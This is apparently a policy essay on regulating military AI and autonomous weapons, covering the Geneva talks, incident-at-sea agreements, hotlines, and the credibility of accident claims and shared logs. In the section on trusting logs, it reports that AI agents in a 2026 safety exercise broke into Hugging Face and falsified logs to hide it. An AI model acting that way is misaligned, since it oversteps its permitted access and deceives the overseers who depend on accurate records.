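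According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, Russia's delegate had said in September that existing international law fully applies to autonomous weapons and that Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions or bans. He also said that the weapons could reduce harm and that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control. Russia wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions".

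The United States has long argued that humanitarian law already forbids the worst uses of autonomous weapons. In 2023 it and several allies proposed draft articles that would have spelled out how existing law applies to these weapons. Løvold reports that it has more recently preferred voluntary guidelines to a new protocol. A State Department spokesman said the department does not "comment on ongoing negotiations".

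Treaty supporters say existing law is too vague without specific rules. Austria argued in September that states need to "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable", and that letting each country interpret the law for itself could undermine it. It said another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would resolve nothing. Brazil had made a similar case in 2025 on behalf of 42 states, which considered the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiations.

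Some governments put agreement ahead of speed. Britain wanted to preserve the consensus the experts had reached. China said it supported continuing to develop rules and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate.

The review conference ran from 16 to 20 November and into the following morning. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. Løvold clearly sympathises with the treaty's supporters, but his account shows how the proposal was weakened. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both had been removed. The members agreed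 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The expert group now has two years to write the text. It will also recommend the text's legal form, and a binding protocol remains possible, as Anews reported. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument was "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, regretted that states had missed an opportunity.

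The outcome gives governments a text to work on and a deadline. But any one of the states that resisted the treaty can still block a binding protocol in 2028, and what they agreed in November does not require any of them to change a weapon before then.

### Voluntary declarations and nuclear pledges

Voluntary declarations are easier to agree on than treaties. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Governments that endorse it promise to test military AI, train the people who use it and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration covers decision-support software as well as weapons. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It has no inspections or penalties.

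The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits in 2023, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). China and the United States both supported the call to action at the first summit in The Hague, but China did not support the more detailed Blueprint for Action that about 60 states endorsed in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The documents differed, so the falling number doesn't prove that interest has declined, but the summits have not brought the main rivals closer to a shared rule.

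Lamberth and Scharre expect that American policy statements will not constrain other states but could influence what they see as acceptable. That influence is hard to measure. A country may endorse the Political Declaration because it already tests its weapons carefully, in which case the declaration has changed nothing. It could have more effect on a government that has no rules of its own yet and needs an example to follow.

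Some states have made narrower pledges that cover only nuclear weapons. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States promised to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The first version of the Political Declaration contained a similar promise, but the version states endorsed in November 2023 did not. Russia has made no comparable public pledge.

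The word "informing" in the 2022 promise could cover the early-warning systems that tell leaders about an attack. The statement by Biden and Xi mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so, like the US Senate's proposed ban, it leaves room for a leader to act on a machine's false alarm. The statement also doesn't define human control, so giving an officer ten seconds to confirm a machine's recommendation might satisfy it.

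Outsiders cannot verify either pledge, and leaders who want to keep control of their nuclear weapons would probably do so without one. But the pledges could discourage threats of automatic launch, because a government that has publicly promised to keep control would find it harder and more embarrassing to convince a rival that it has given it up.

Such pledges can also lose support at home. In June 2026, President Trump withdrew the American rule on human involvement in nuclear decisions. This did not formally cancel either international statement, but it gave other governments reason to ask whether the United States still considers itself committed to them.

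### Do rules meant to protect civilians prevent escalation?

Humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A different part of international law, chiefly the UN Charter, governs whether a state may use force at all.

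An attack can therefore satisfy humanitarian law and still start a war. B's warship is a military target, so if A's vessel hits it accurately with no civilians nearby, the shot may break none of the rules that the Geneva talks aim to clarify. It could still violate the Charter, but the September text no longer covers that part of the law.

Even the stricter rules the Red Cross wants would leave this gap. In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to "military objectives by nature". A warship is one of the clearest examples of such an objective. These rules could save many civilians and soldiers, but A's vessel could comply with both rules and still fire on B's ship.

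The agreements also cover different kinds of system, and none covers all of them in detail.

| Kind of system | Geneva elements of September 2026 | Political Declaration | Biden–Xi statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Yes, if they can kill without an operator's intervention | Yes | Only the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Decision support | Perhaps, if linked to an autonomous weapon | Yes | Only the decision to use nuclear weapons |
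| Early warning and nuclear command | No, because the convention covers conventional weapons | In general terms | The launch decision, but not the warning |
| Cyber agents | Probably only if their attacks can kill | In general terms | No |

The humanitarian rules may still reduce escalation indirectly. If states have to keep weapons under human control and understand their likely effects, fewer weapons should fire by accident. Like the American directive, the Geneva text would do less to prevent inadvertent escalation. States could address this by adding, for example, a duty to consider how a rival might interpret a weapon's behaviour before deploying it near the rival's forces, but nothing in the chair's summary suggests that they have.

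Arms control has dealt with escalation before. Lamberth and Scharre list the fear that a weapon will encourage a first strike as one reason states limit it, citing missile defences and nuclear weapons in space. The United States and the Soviet Union led those efforts because each feared what the other might do. Two rivals could take the same approach to AI without the consent of 126 other governments. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but it does not limit any weapons.

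Treaty supporters could also negotiate their own treaty outside the convention, as other governments did with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Løvold argues that serious states now have to look elsewhere. Without Russia and the United States, supporters could probably agree on stronger rules, and the treaty might make autonomous weapons less respectable even among countries that refused to sign. But it would not bind those countries. If A and B were among them, the treaty could affect the crisis in the strait only by making such weapons harder to buy or more embarrassing to use.

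## Can agreed rules for encounters keep incidents small?

States can also agree on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. Such an agreement is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary or agreed step that reduces suspicion without limiting weapons. The best-known example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 25 May 1972.

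### How the 1972 agreement worked

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other on purpose, and aircraft made mock attacks on ships. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes a Soviet bomber that made several close passes of the American carrier USS Essex in May 1968. On the next pass it crashed into the sea, killing the whole crew.

INCSEA requires ships to avoid collisions and keep out of the other side's formations. A ship spying on another must stay at a safe distance. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights on their bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics above them. Ships that manoeuvre near each other must use recognised international signals, so that each captain knows what the other is about to do. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, each side should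 normally give three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The agreement sets no minimum distances, so captains have to judge for themselves what "well clear" means. Moscow wanted minimum distances but the US Navy did not, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

If a captain broke a rule, the other side complained through a naval attaché, an officer posted to its embassy. Delegations from the two navies also met every year to review the incidents. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that before the first review, in 1973, the head of the American delegation told his team not to boast or spy, and to accept that the Russians could be right. In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that the Soviets had stopped some kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them at a review, and that the Americans had changed how they approached Soviet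 bombers after a Soviet complaint.

### Did it reduce incidents?

Within two years of the agreement, the number of incidents fell from 100 a year to 40, according to Pedrozo. He took the figures from a 2009 article by a retired admiral and does not say what counted as an incident. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, without a serious incident between them. Pedrozo attributes this partly to INCSEA.

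But these were also the years of détente, when relations between the two countries were better. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) lists détente among the causes of the agreement, along with fear that an incident would escalate and the growing similarity of the two navies' surveillance operations. Better relations could therefore have produced both the agreement and the fall in incidents.

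The years after détente are a better test of the Incidents at Sea (IncSea) agreement. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American officials complained of eight incidents in 16 days involving the USS Harlan County, which was watching a Soviet exercise. They considered postponing the agreement's annual review. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that Moscow could then claim the United States had breached the agreement, and said the review was the place to raise the complaints. The delegation went to Moscow two weeks later but skipped the lavish social events, according to Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*.

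In September 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships interfered with American and Japanese recovery work. The United States protested under the agreement, and the commander of its Pacific Fleet recalled that the harassment stopped. Two years later, Lehman said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Relations were poor by then, and the two fleets were meeting more often, according to the abstract of Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*.

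Détente therefore can't explain the whole improvement. But most of this testimony comes from American officers and officials who worked with the agreement, and nobody knows how the fleets would have behaved without it. Both navies also wanted the agreement to last. It gave the Soviet navy a direct relationship with the US Navy, which the Red Army did not have with the US Army.

The agreement worked less well in disputed waters. In February 1988, two Soviet warships rammed two American ones in the Black Sea, where the Americans were testing Soviet territorial claims. INCSEA was written for the high seas, so it helps less when one side believes the other has entered its territory. That is discouraging for states A and B, which both claim the strait.

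Rules can also limit the harm when they fail to prevent a clash. Chinese and Indian troops fought in the Himalayas in 2020 despite a series of border agreements, but they generally avoided using firearms, as agreements from 1996 and 2005 required. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre think this probably reduced the death toll. They discuss the case in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute.

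### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998. It set up regular talks similar to INCSEA's reviews but included no detailed rules for encounters. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea, and China held the American crew for 11 days. In March 2009, two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag a cable that the American surveillance ship Impeccable was towing, then stopped in front of the ship, forcing it to make an emergency stop.

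Redden and Saunders argue that China objected to American surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, and harassed American ships to make that surveillance riskier. They do not blame a lack of rules, because rules for such encounters already existed. A rule against dangerous manoeuvres can achieve little when one side wants the other to feel in danger. Pedrozo, who worked on the 1998 negotiations and opposes an American–Chinese version of INCSEA, adds that Chinese law-enforcement agencies carried out most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009. An agreement between navies would not cover those agencies.

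In 2014 the United States and China added rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air. *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, calls their existing understandings voluntary and ambiguous. Horowitz and Scharre noted in 2021 that incidents had continued, though there might have been more without the rules.

The US-China maritime talks have been easier to interrupt than the INCSEA reviews. They stopped in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The two navies therefore lost the channel for 20 months of tense relations, when they were most likely to need it.

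The latest meeting took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, while Presidents Trump and Xi held a summit in Shenzhen. Officers reviewed how both sides had followed the 2014 rules over the past year, discussed safety measures and agreed on topics for 2027, according to the Chinese navy's account in Global Times (2026). That account does not mention uncrewed vessels or AI. After talks in Hawaii in May, the Chinese navy also repeated its older objection to "close-in reconnaissance" (Global Times, *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety*, 2026). The regular meetings are a good sign, but they resumed while relations were improving and may not survive the next crisis.

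### Five measures for autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre propose several confidence-building measures for military AI as ideas to examine rather than recommendations. The table applies four of them to state A. It also includes notice of tests, which extends their suggestion that states share information about planned deployments in disputed areas.

| Measure | What A reveals | What A gains | Why A might cheat |
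|---|---|---|---|
| An agreement on autonomous incidents | How its vessels react when a ship comes close or opens fire | B's captains can avoid provoking them | Obeying the rules could make the vessels useless in a fight |
| Markings or radio signals for uncrewed vessels | Which vessels B could sink without killing anyone | B is less likely to take an odd manoeuvre for an officer's decision | A false marking could mislead B about which vessels matter |
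| Notice of tests | When and where it will try out a new system | B is less likely to mistake a test for an attack | Notice gives B time to send a ship to watch |
| Zones closed to autonomous vessels | Little about its software, but where it fears an incident | Its software cannot misread B's ships there | The vessels may be most useful in exactly those waters |
| Shared testing standards | How it decides that a system is ready | Fewer accidents with B's systems | Skipping tests puts weapons into service sooner |

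An **agreement on autonomous incidents** would regulate how autonomous systems behave, since rivals can see behavior even when they can't inspect the code. Horowitz and Scharre would prefer rules that states have a selfish reason to keep. For instance, an army that refuses to take prisoners gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. They warn that rules collapse when obeying them puts a state at too great a disadvantage. Before the First World War, naval law required attackers to follow certain procedures when they stopped a ship. Submarines had to surface to follow these procedures, which exposed them to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare.

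A state could also announce a rule on its own, such as that its vessels will fire only if fired on first. If both sides did this and their software worked, neither side's vessels would start a fight. But A's vessel already had a similar rule, because it was programmed to fire when its software registered an attack. Such a rule is only as reliable as the software's ability to recognise an attack. A stricter rule would let the vessel fire only after something had hit it, which is easier to accept when there is no crew aboard.

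**Markings** are hard to make believable. A fighter pilot can tip a wing to show another pilot the missiles underneath, but B could not confirm by sight that a light meaning "autonomous" was truthful. A marking that means only "uncrewed" would be easier to check and would still help B's captain. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal others trust but misunderstand could be more dangerous than no signal.

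**Notice of tests** has an encouraging precedent in missile launches. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) find in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that modest agreements between two states to announce launches have been durable and successful. But missile notices are easier to check, because other states can detect a large launch and compare it with the notice. A test of new targeting software may look like an ordinary patrol, so one state couldn't tell whether the other had announced all of its tests.

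**Closed zones** are hardest to agree on where they would help most. If A keeps its vessels out of the strait, B may present this as an admission that the strait isn't A's. Horowitz and Scharre expect zones to work best where both sides accept that a dispute exists and already have arrangements to keep their forces apart. A and B could state in the agreement that staying out does not affect either side's claim.

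**Shared testing standards** could make a rival's weapons safer in a crisis but also more reliable in a war. Nobody could verify that a state followed the standards, and states face the most pressure to skip tests just before and during a war.

### Preventing a crisis and preparing for one

Puscas wrote *AI and International Security* for the first phase of a project on confidence-building measures for AI at UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The report sorts the risks into two groups. The first comes from the technology itself and includes unsafe design, cyberattacks on AI systems and people who trust a system too much or too little. The second concerns global security and includes miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons. The report does not yet propose any measures, but its list shows a gap in the five measures above, which deal mainly with malfunctions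 and misunderstandings. Of those five, only testing standards could do much about a hacker who takes over a vessel.

No set of measures can prevent every kind of incident, so states also need to prepare for those that happen anyway. Closed zones and testing standards make a first shot less likely. Joint exercises, an agreed procedure for nearby ships, and an officer whom the other side can call at any hour help in the hours after a shot is fired. INCSEA had both rules to prevent collisions and a complaints system for the incidents that still occurred.

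Preparation should be easier to negotiate. A can promise to answer B's calls and to withdraw its vessel after any shot, and neither promise requires it to give up a weapon or reveal how its targeting software works. A also has little reason to cheat, because it would probably want to talk to B after an accident.

### What changes when nobody is aboard

INCSEA relies on an officer on each ship who can see a signal and understand it. On an uncrewed vessel, the signal reaches only the software, or an officer ashore watching a video feed. Jamming could cut the link to shore, and then nobody could recall the vessel even if both governments wanted to stop. An agreement would need to specify a radio channel that reaches a person and what the vessel must do if it loses contact, such as hold fire and leave the area.

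The rules would also have to be more exact. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a human officer can follow an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while a machine follows its programming. Software can't apply "well clear" until someone turns it into a number, so the rules would probably have to specify the distances that the 1972 agreement left out. Suppose A and B choose one nautical mile. A ship at 30 knots covers that in two minutes, which gives the officer ashore some time to react. But B's captains would also know exactly how close they could come if they wanted to harass the vessel.

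Mock attacks would become more dangerous too. An experienced crew may recognise that a gun pointed at them is a bluff, but software may classify it as an attack.

It is also less clear who is responsible. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would follow the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which defines a warship as a vessel under the command of a commissioned officer and "manned by a crew" under naval discipline (text in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974). Read literally, this definition excludes A's patrol vessel. A and B could fill the gap by naming a responsible officer for each vessel and agreeing that a state answers for whatever its vessels do, even if a fault or a hacker caused it.

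If B complained that A's AI-controlled vessels cut across its ships' bows, A could correct all the vessels with one software update, which is easier than relying on each human captain to obey an order. A could reverse the update just as easily.

The law gives less guidance on whether B may seize or sink the vessel. The 1958 convention protects state ships on non-commercial government service from the jurisdiction of other states on the high seas, so A's vessel would probably be protected from seizure there even if it isn't a warship. But B claims the strait as its own waters and could deny that the rule applies. The protection also doesn't settle whether sinking an uncrewed vessel is an armed attack that justifies force in return. This question already matters in practice, since drones have been involved in escalatory incidents in places such as the South China Sea and the Strait of Hormuz.

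A and B could agree in advance to treat the loss of an uncrewed vessel as property damage and settle it with compensation. This would reduce the pressure on A to retaliate, but B could then sink A's vessels one after another at a known price. A might accept the rule for collisions but refuse it for deliberate attacks.

### The patrol vessel under an incidents agreement

Suppose A and B had signed an agreement before the night of the shooting. A would have told B that the vessel was armed and uncrewed, the vessel would have shown an agreed light, and both sides would have kept their ships at least one nautical mile apart. If the software misread a routine manoeuvre at close range, the agreement might well have prevented the shot, because B's captain would have known to stay away. But if the software failed for a reason unrelated to B's ship, the vessel would have fired anyway.

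After the shot, the vessel withdraws and B's captain calls the officer responsible for it. The two navies can check whether B's ship had crossed the one-mile line. If it hadn't, A can admit that its vessel broke the rules without admitting that anyone ordered the attack, though B's leaders still have to decide whether they believe that no one did.

INCSEA's successes involved harassment and near misses, so they offer little guidance at this stage, when gunfire has killed sailors. Annual reviews could gradually reduce close passes in the strait, but B's government has to respond to the deaths within hours or days.

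The agreement would also do much less if A had sent the vessel to push B's navy out of the strait. A would have a reason to let the vessel cross the one-mile line, much as Chinese ships took risks to discourage American surveillance. B could prove the breach and complain, but A would already have accepted that risk.

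## Can crisis communication be fast enough and believed?

After A's vessel fires on B's sailors, A's government wants B to know that nobody ordered the attack. The message has to reach B before B retaliates, and B has to believe it. Governments set up hotlines, direct links between two capitals or two military headquarters, mainly to send messages quickly, but it is harder to get the other side to believe them.

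### What a hotline does

The best-known hotline grew out of the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. One long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took the Americans nearly 12 hours to receive and decode. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August.

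The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teleprinter link, not a telephone. Each side typed in its own language, and the receiving side translated the message. Writing is slower than speech, but it reduces the risk of mistranslation and lets advisers study the text before anyone answers.

The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, though it carried a threat as quickly as it carried reassurance. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet officers who saw American warplanes heading for the war zone might otherwise have thought the United States was joining in. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military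 action if Israel did not stop its advance, and Johnson moved his Mediterranean fleet closer to Syria.

A hotline can also carry messages that the other side doesn't believe. When President Jimmy Carter protested over the hotline against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops. Carter publicly called this false, since the Afghan president who had supposedly invited them had died in the Soviet takeover.

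### Calls that nobody answered

A hotline also needs the other side to be willing to talk. After the collision near Hainan Island in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who did not take their calls. The two countries later added a telephone link between their defence ministries. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said that the few times Americans had used a hotline to China, it had rung for hours unanswered.

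China has also closed channels on purpose. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Beijing suspended the hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and that the two countries have made only limited use of it since agreeing in November 2023 to revive it.

During that gap, in early 2023, a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China said it was a civilian weather airship that had blown off course, while the United States called it a surveillance balloon and shot it down on 4 February. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart that day. China refused, and its defence ministry later explained that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

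None of these failures came from slow equipment. An official who answers the phone in the first hours may have no authority to say anything, so not answering is safer. A government may also refuse to talk to show anger. Some American analysts suspect that Chinese leaders see hotlines as a safety belt that would let the US Navy take more risks near China's coast; if so, better technology would not help.

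### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The officers who direct military operations in India and Pakistan have had their own hotline for decades. Unlike the link between Washington and Moscow, it connects people who can tell troops to stop firing, and the two armies use it routinely as well as in crises.

In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role, and on 7 May India struck what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. India's director general of military operations, Rajiv Ghai, later said he had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, who rebuffed him and indicated that a severe response was coming. India wanted to present the strikes as limited, but such a message cannot calm a government that understands it and still intends to retaliate.

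Four days of fighting with missiles, drones and artillery followed. On 10 May the two officers spoke and agreed to stop all military action from 5 p.m. Indian time. According to India's foreign ministry, Pakistan's diplomats asked for the call at 12:37 p.m., the Pakistani side at first had technical trouble connecting to the hotline, and the officers talked at 3:35. Nearly three hours passed between the request and the conversation, even though both sides were ready to talk. Each accused the other of breaking the ceasefire that evening, but it held after that.

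The hotline gave both armies a simple way to carry out a ceasefire, but it is much less clear that the hotline caused it. American officials had been phoning both governments, and President Trump announced the ceasefire and took credit for it. India insists that the two armies arranged it directly. On either account, the armies used the hotline to end the fighting only once both governments wanted to stop.

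### How many blows come before the message

A rough time budget shows how fast a crisis can outrun a message. The figures are invented, but none of them is extravagant.

| Step after the shot | Minutes | Total so far | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's headquarters learns that its vessel has fired | 5 | 5 | An automatic alert from the vessel |
| A's officers check what happened | 15 | 20 | Records that the vessel has already sent ashore |
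| They reach a leader who can approve a message | 20 | 40 | Permission for a duty officer to send it |
| The message reaches B's leaders | 10 | 50 | A hotline with staff on duty at both ends |

Before B's leaders read A's message, the two navies will have exchanged blows five times at a rate of one exchange every 10 minutes, or fifty times at a rate of one a minute.

In the simple model where each response is 50% more intense than the last move, the intensity after five exchanges is nearly 58 times that of the first shot.

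After those 50 minutes, B's leaders still have to decide what to do and send orders. If deciding takes 20 minutes and getting an order to every ship takes another 10, the fighting stops no sooner than 80 minutes after the first shot.

A perfect hotline would remove only the last 10 minutes of A's 50-minute delay. Four exchanges at the slower pace, or 40 at the faster one, would still happen before A's message arrived. A could save much more time by sending a short message before it knows the cause. A duty officer could have standing permission to tell B, as soon as headquarters learns of the shot, that an uncrewed vessel has fired, that A is investigating and that all of A's vessels have orders to hold fire. That message would arrive after 15 minutes, when there would have been only one exchange at the slower pace or 15 at the faster one.

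Such a message makes a promise that B can check, because B's captains can see whether A's other vessels have stopped firing. It also doesn't claim that the shot was an accident, so the investigation can't later prove A wrong about that. However, an officer acting alone may promise more than A's forces can deliver, for instance if jamming has cut the link to some of the vessels.

A could go further and have the vessel itself announce on an open radio channel that it has fired and has now stopped. This would take seconds, but a hacker who had taken over the vessel or a captain who wanted B to lower its guard could send the same announcement.

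At one exchange a minute, even a message that takes 15 minutes arrives too late to prevent most of the damage, so communication depends on rules that slow the fighting down. If A has programmed its vessels to cease fire after a first burst, and B's captains have orders to wait for instructions unless someone fires at them again, there may be no second exchange for an hour. The ordinary message, which takes 50 minutes, would then arrive in time.

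### Why B may not believe that it was an accident

Suppose A's message that the shot was an accident reaches B in time. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief given new evidence, shows how much the message should change B's mind.

B's leaders initially see a 10% chance that a shot like this is an accident. They assume that a state whose weapon fired by accident says so 95% of the time. But a state that attacked on purpose may also call it an accident to escape retaliation. Suppose deliberate attackers do this 60% of the time.

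Out of 1,000 such incidents, 100 would be accidents and 900 would be deliberate attacks. B would hear "accident" in 95 of the 100 accidents and in 540 of the 900 attacks. Only 95 of the 635 claims would be true, which is about 15%:

0.10 × 0.95 ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.095 ÷ 0.635 ≈ 0.15

A's claim has therefore raised B's estimate of the chance of an accident only from 10% to 15%, although A is telling the truth. If A said nothing, the estimate would fall to about 1%, since only 5 of the 365 silent states would be innocent. A has to make the claim, but so would almost any state in its position, so the claim is weak evidence.

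States have told this kind of lie. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, the United States said that a weather research aircraft had strayed over the border after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen. Khrushchev then revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot alive and recovered much of the wreckage.

Now suppose that A backs its claim with vessel logs that B's experts can check, and that only 10% of deliberate attackers could produce logs that pass. B would then see 95 true claims and 90 false ones, and its estimate of the probability of an accident would rise to about 51%.

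Whether 51% is enough depends on which mistake B considers worse. If B considers retaliating for an accident twice as bad as leaving a deliberate attack unanswered, it should hold back once the chance of an accident is above one in three. With only the bare claim, the chance is well below that threshold, but with the logs it is well above. If B considers the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the logs are only just enough.

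The result is also very sensitive to what B believed before the message arrived.

| B's belief in an accident before the message | After a bare claim | After a claim with checkable logs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 51% |
| 30% | 40% | 80% |
| 50% | 61% | 90% |

Logs change B's mind far more than a bare claim does, but B's initial estimate of whether the claim is true also matters a lot. A government that starts at 50% and hears only the claim ends up more convinced than one that starts at 10% and sees the logs. A can raise B's initial estimate long before a crisis, for instance by honestly reporting earlier malfunctions. The United States quickly accepted Israel's explanation that it had attacked the USS Liberty by mistake, partly because Israel had little obvious reason to attack an American ship, although some survivors never accepted it.

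The circumstances of an incident can also suggest whether it was deliberate. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew about 120 kilometres into Pakistan. India took two days to admit it, far longer than any time budget would allow, but Pakistan did not retaliate. A single missile without a warhead, fired in a quiet month, looked much more like a blunder than the start of a war. The shot in the strait would be harder to explain, because it killed people in the middle of a confrontation.

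The calculation leaves out the important facts that B's leaders would be angry and would have no agreed percentages to work from. They might decide that a state that lets software kill their sailors deserves punishment whether or not anyone gave an order. Simulated crises played by language models have also included accidents that only one side knew about.

### Why states keep their logs to themselves

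If logs are worth so much, an innocent state should be eager to hand them over. In practice it has several reasons not to.

The logs would expose the vessel's weaknesses, which B's navy would want to know even if B's government accepted the explanation. They may also contain intelligence from other ships, satellites or allies, and A might need an ally's permission to release it.

Logs can also embarrass the government that releases them. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, American officials first said the aircraft had been descending towards the ship. The ship's own recordings later showed it had been climbing. A government therefore has a reason to withhold recordings if it has already given its version of events, and to delay releasing them until it has read them, which uses up the time available to communicate.

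Sharing logs once also sets a precedent. If A hands them over after a genuine accident, B will expect them next time and will see a refusal as an admission of guilt. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation of the missile that landed on its territory in 2022. India held its own inquiry instead and dismissed three air force officers.

Keeping logs secret also has a drawback, because an innocent state that does so looks guiltier once some states share theirs. Suppose innocent states share good logs in only 50 of the same 100 accidents and make a bare claim in another 45. Deliberate attackers share convincing fakes in 90 of their 900 attacks and make a bare claim in 450. A bare claim is now true in 45 of 495 cases, or about 9%, so it leaves B slightly more suspicious than before A said anything.

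B must also be able to trust the logs, which is a separate problem when software writes them. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report relayed by Voice of America. A government whose AI systems falsified their logs might share false records in good faith.

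As a partial solution, the vessel could send its records immediately to a separate computer that the vessel's software cannot alter. A could also give B a short code calculated from each batch of records, which would not reveal their contents. If A later released a batch, B could recalculate the code and check whether anyone had changed the records since A sent the code. But a match would not prove that the records were accurate when the vessel made them, and a state planning a deliberate attack could prepare false records in advance.

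A might also share only the most important part, such as the list of commands officers ashore sent in the minutes before the shot. This would reveal little about the sensors, though B would still have to trust that the list was complete. A neutral expert could examine everything and report only a conclusion, but A and B would have to choose that expert before the crisis, since they would be unlikely to agree on one within 50 minutes.

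### The US–China channel for AI incidents

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026 produced an agreement between the United States and China to set up what may become the first hotline specifically for AI. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the countries would hold an "AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that the White House fact sheet contained the same two commitments but used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

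Neither text defines an incident. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest description in November, when he said either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not specify what would count as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

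Outside experts have suggested possible triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent entering websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

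The channel also depends on what governments learn from their own companies. Triolo argued that each country would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own government, and that the two countries would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. This adds a step at the start of the time budget, because a company must notice and report an incident before its government can warn the rival.

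It is also unclear whether the channel would cover A's patrol vessel. The officials in charge are Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade talks. China's commerce ministry said they had set up the dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism and had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The Chinese foreign ministry's text lists a planned agreement on military crisis communication separately. This suggests the channel is meant for commercial AI models that cause damage across borders, not for weapons. If A and B had a similar arrangement, A's admiral would probably have to use a different channel.

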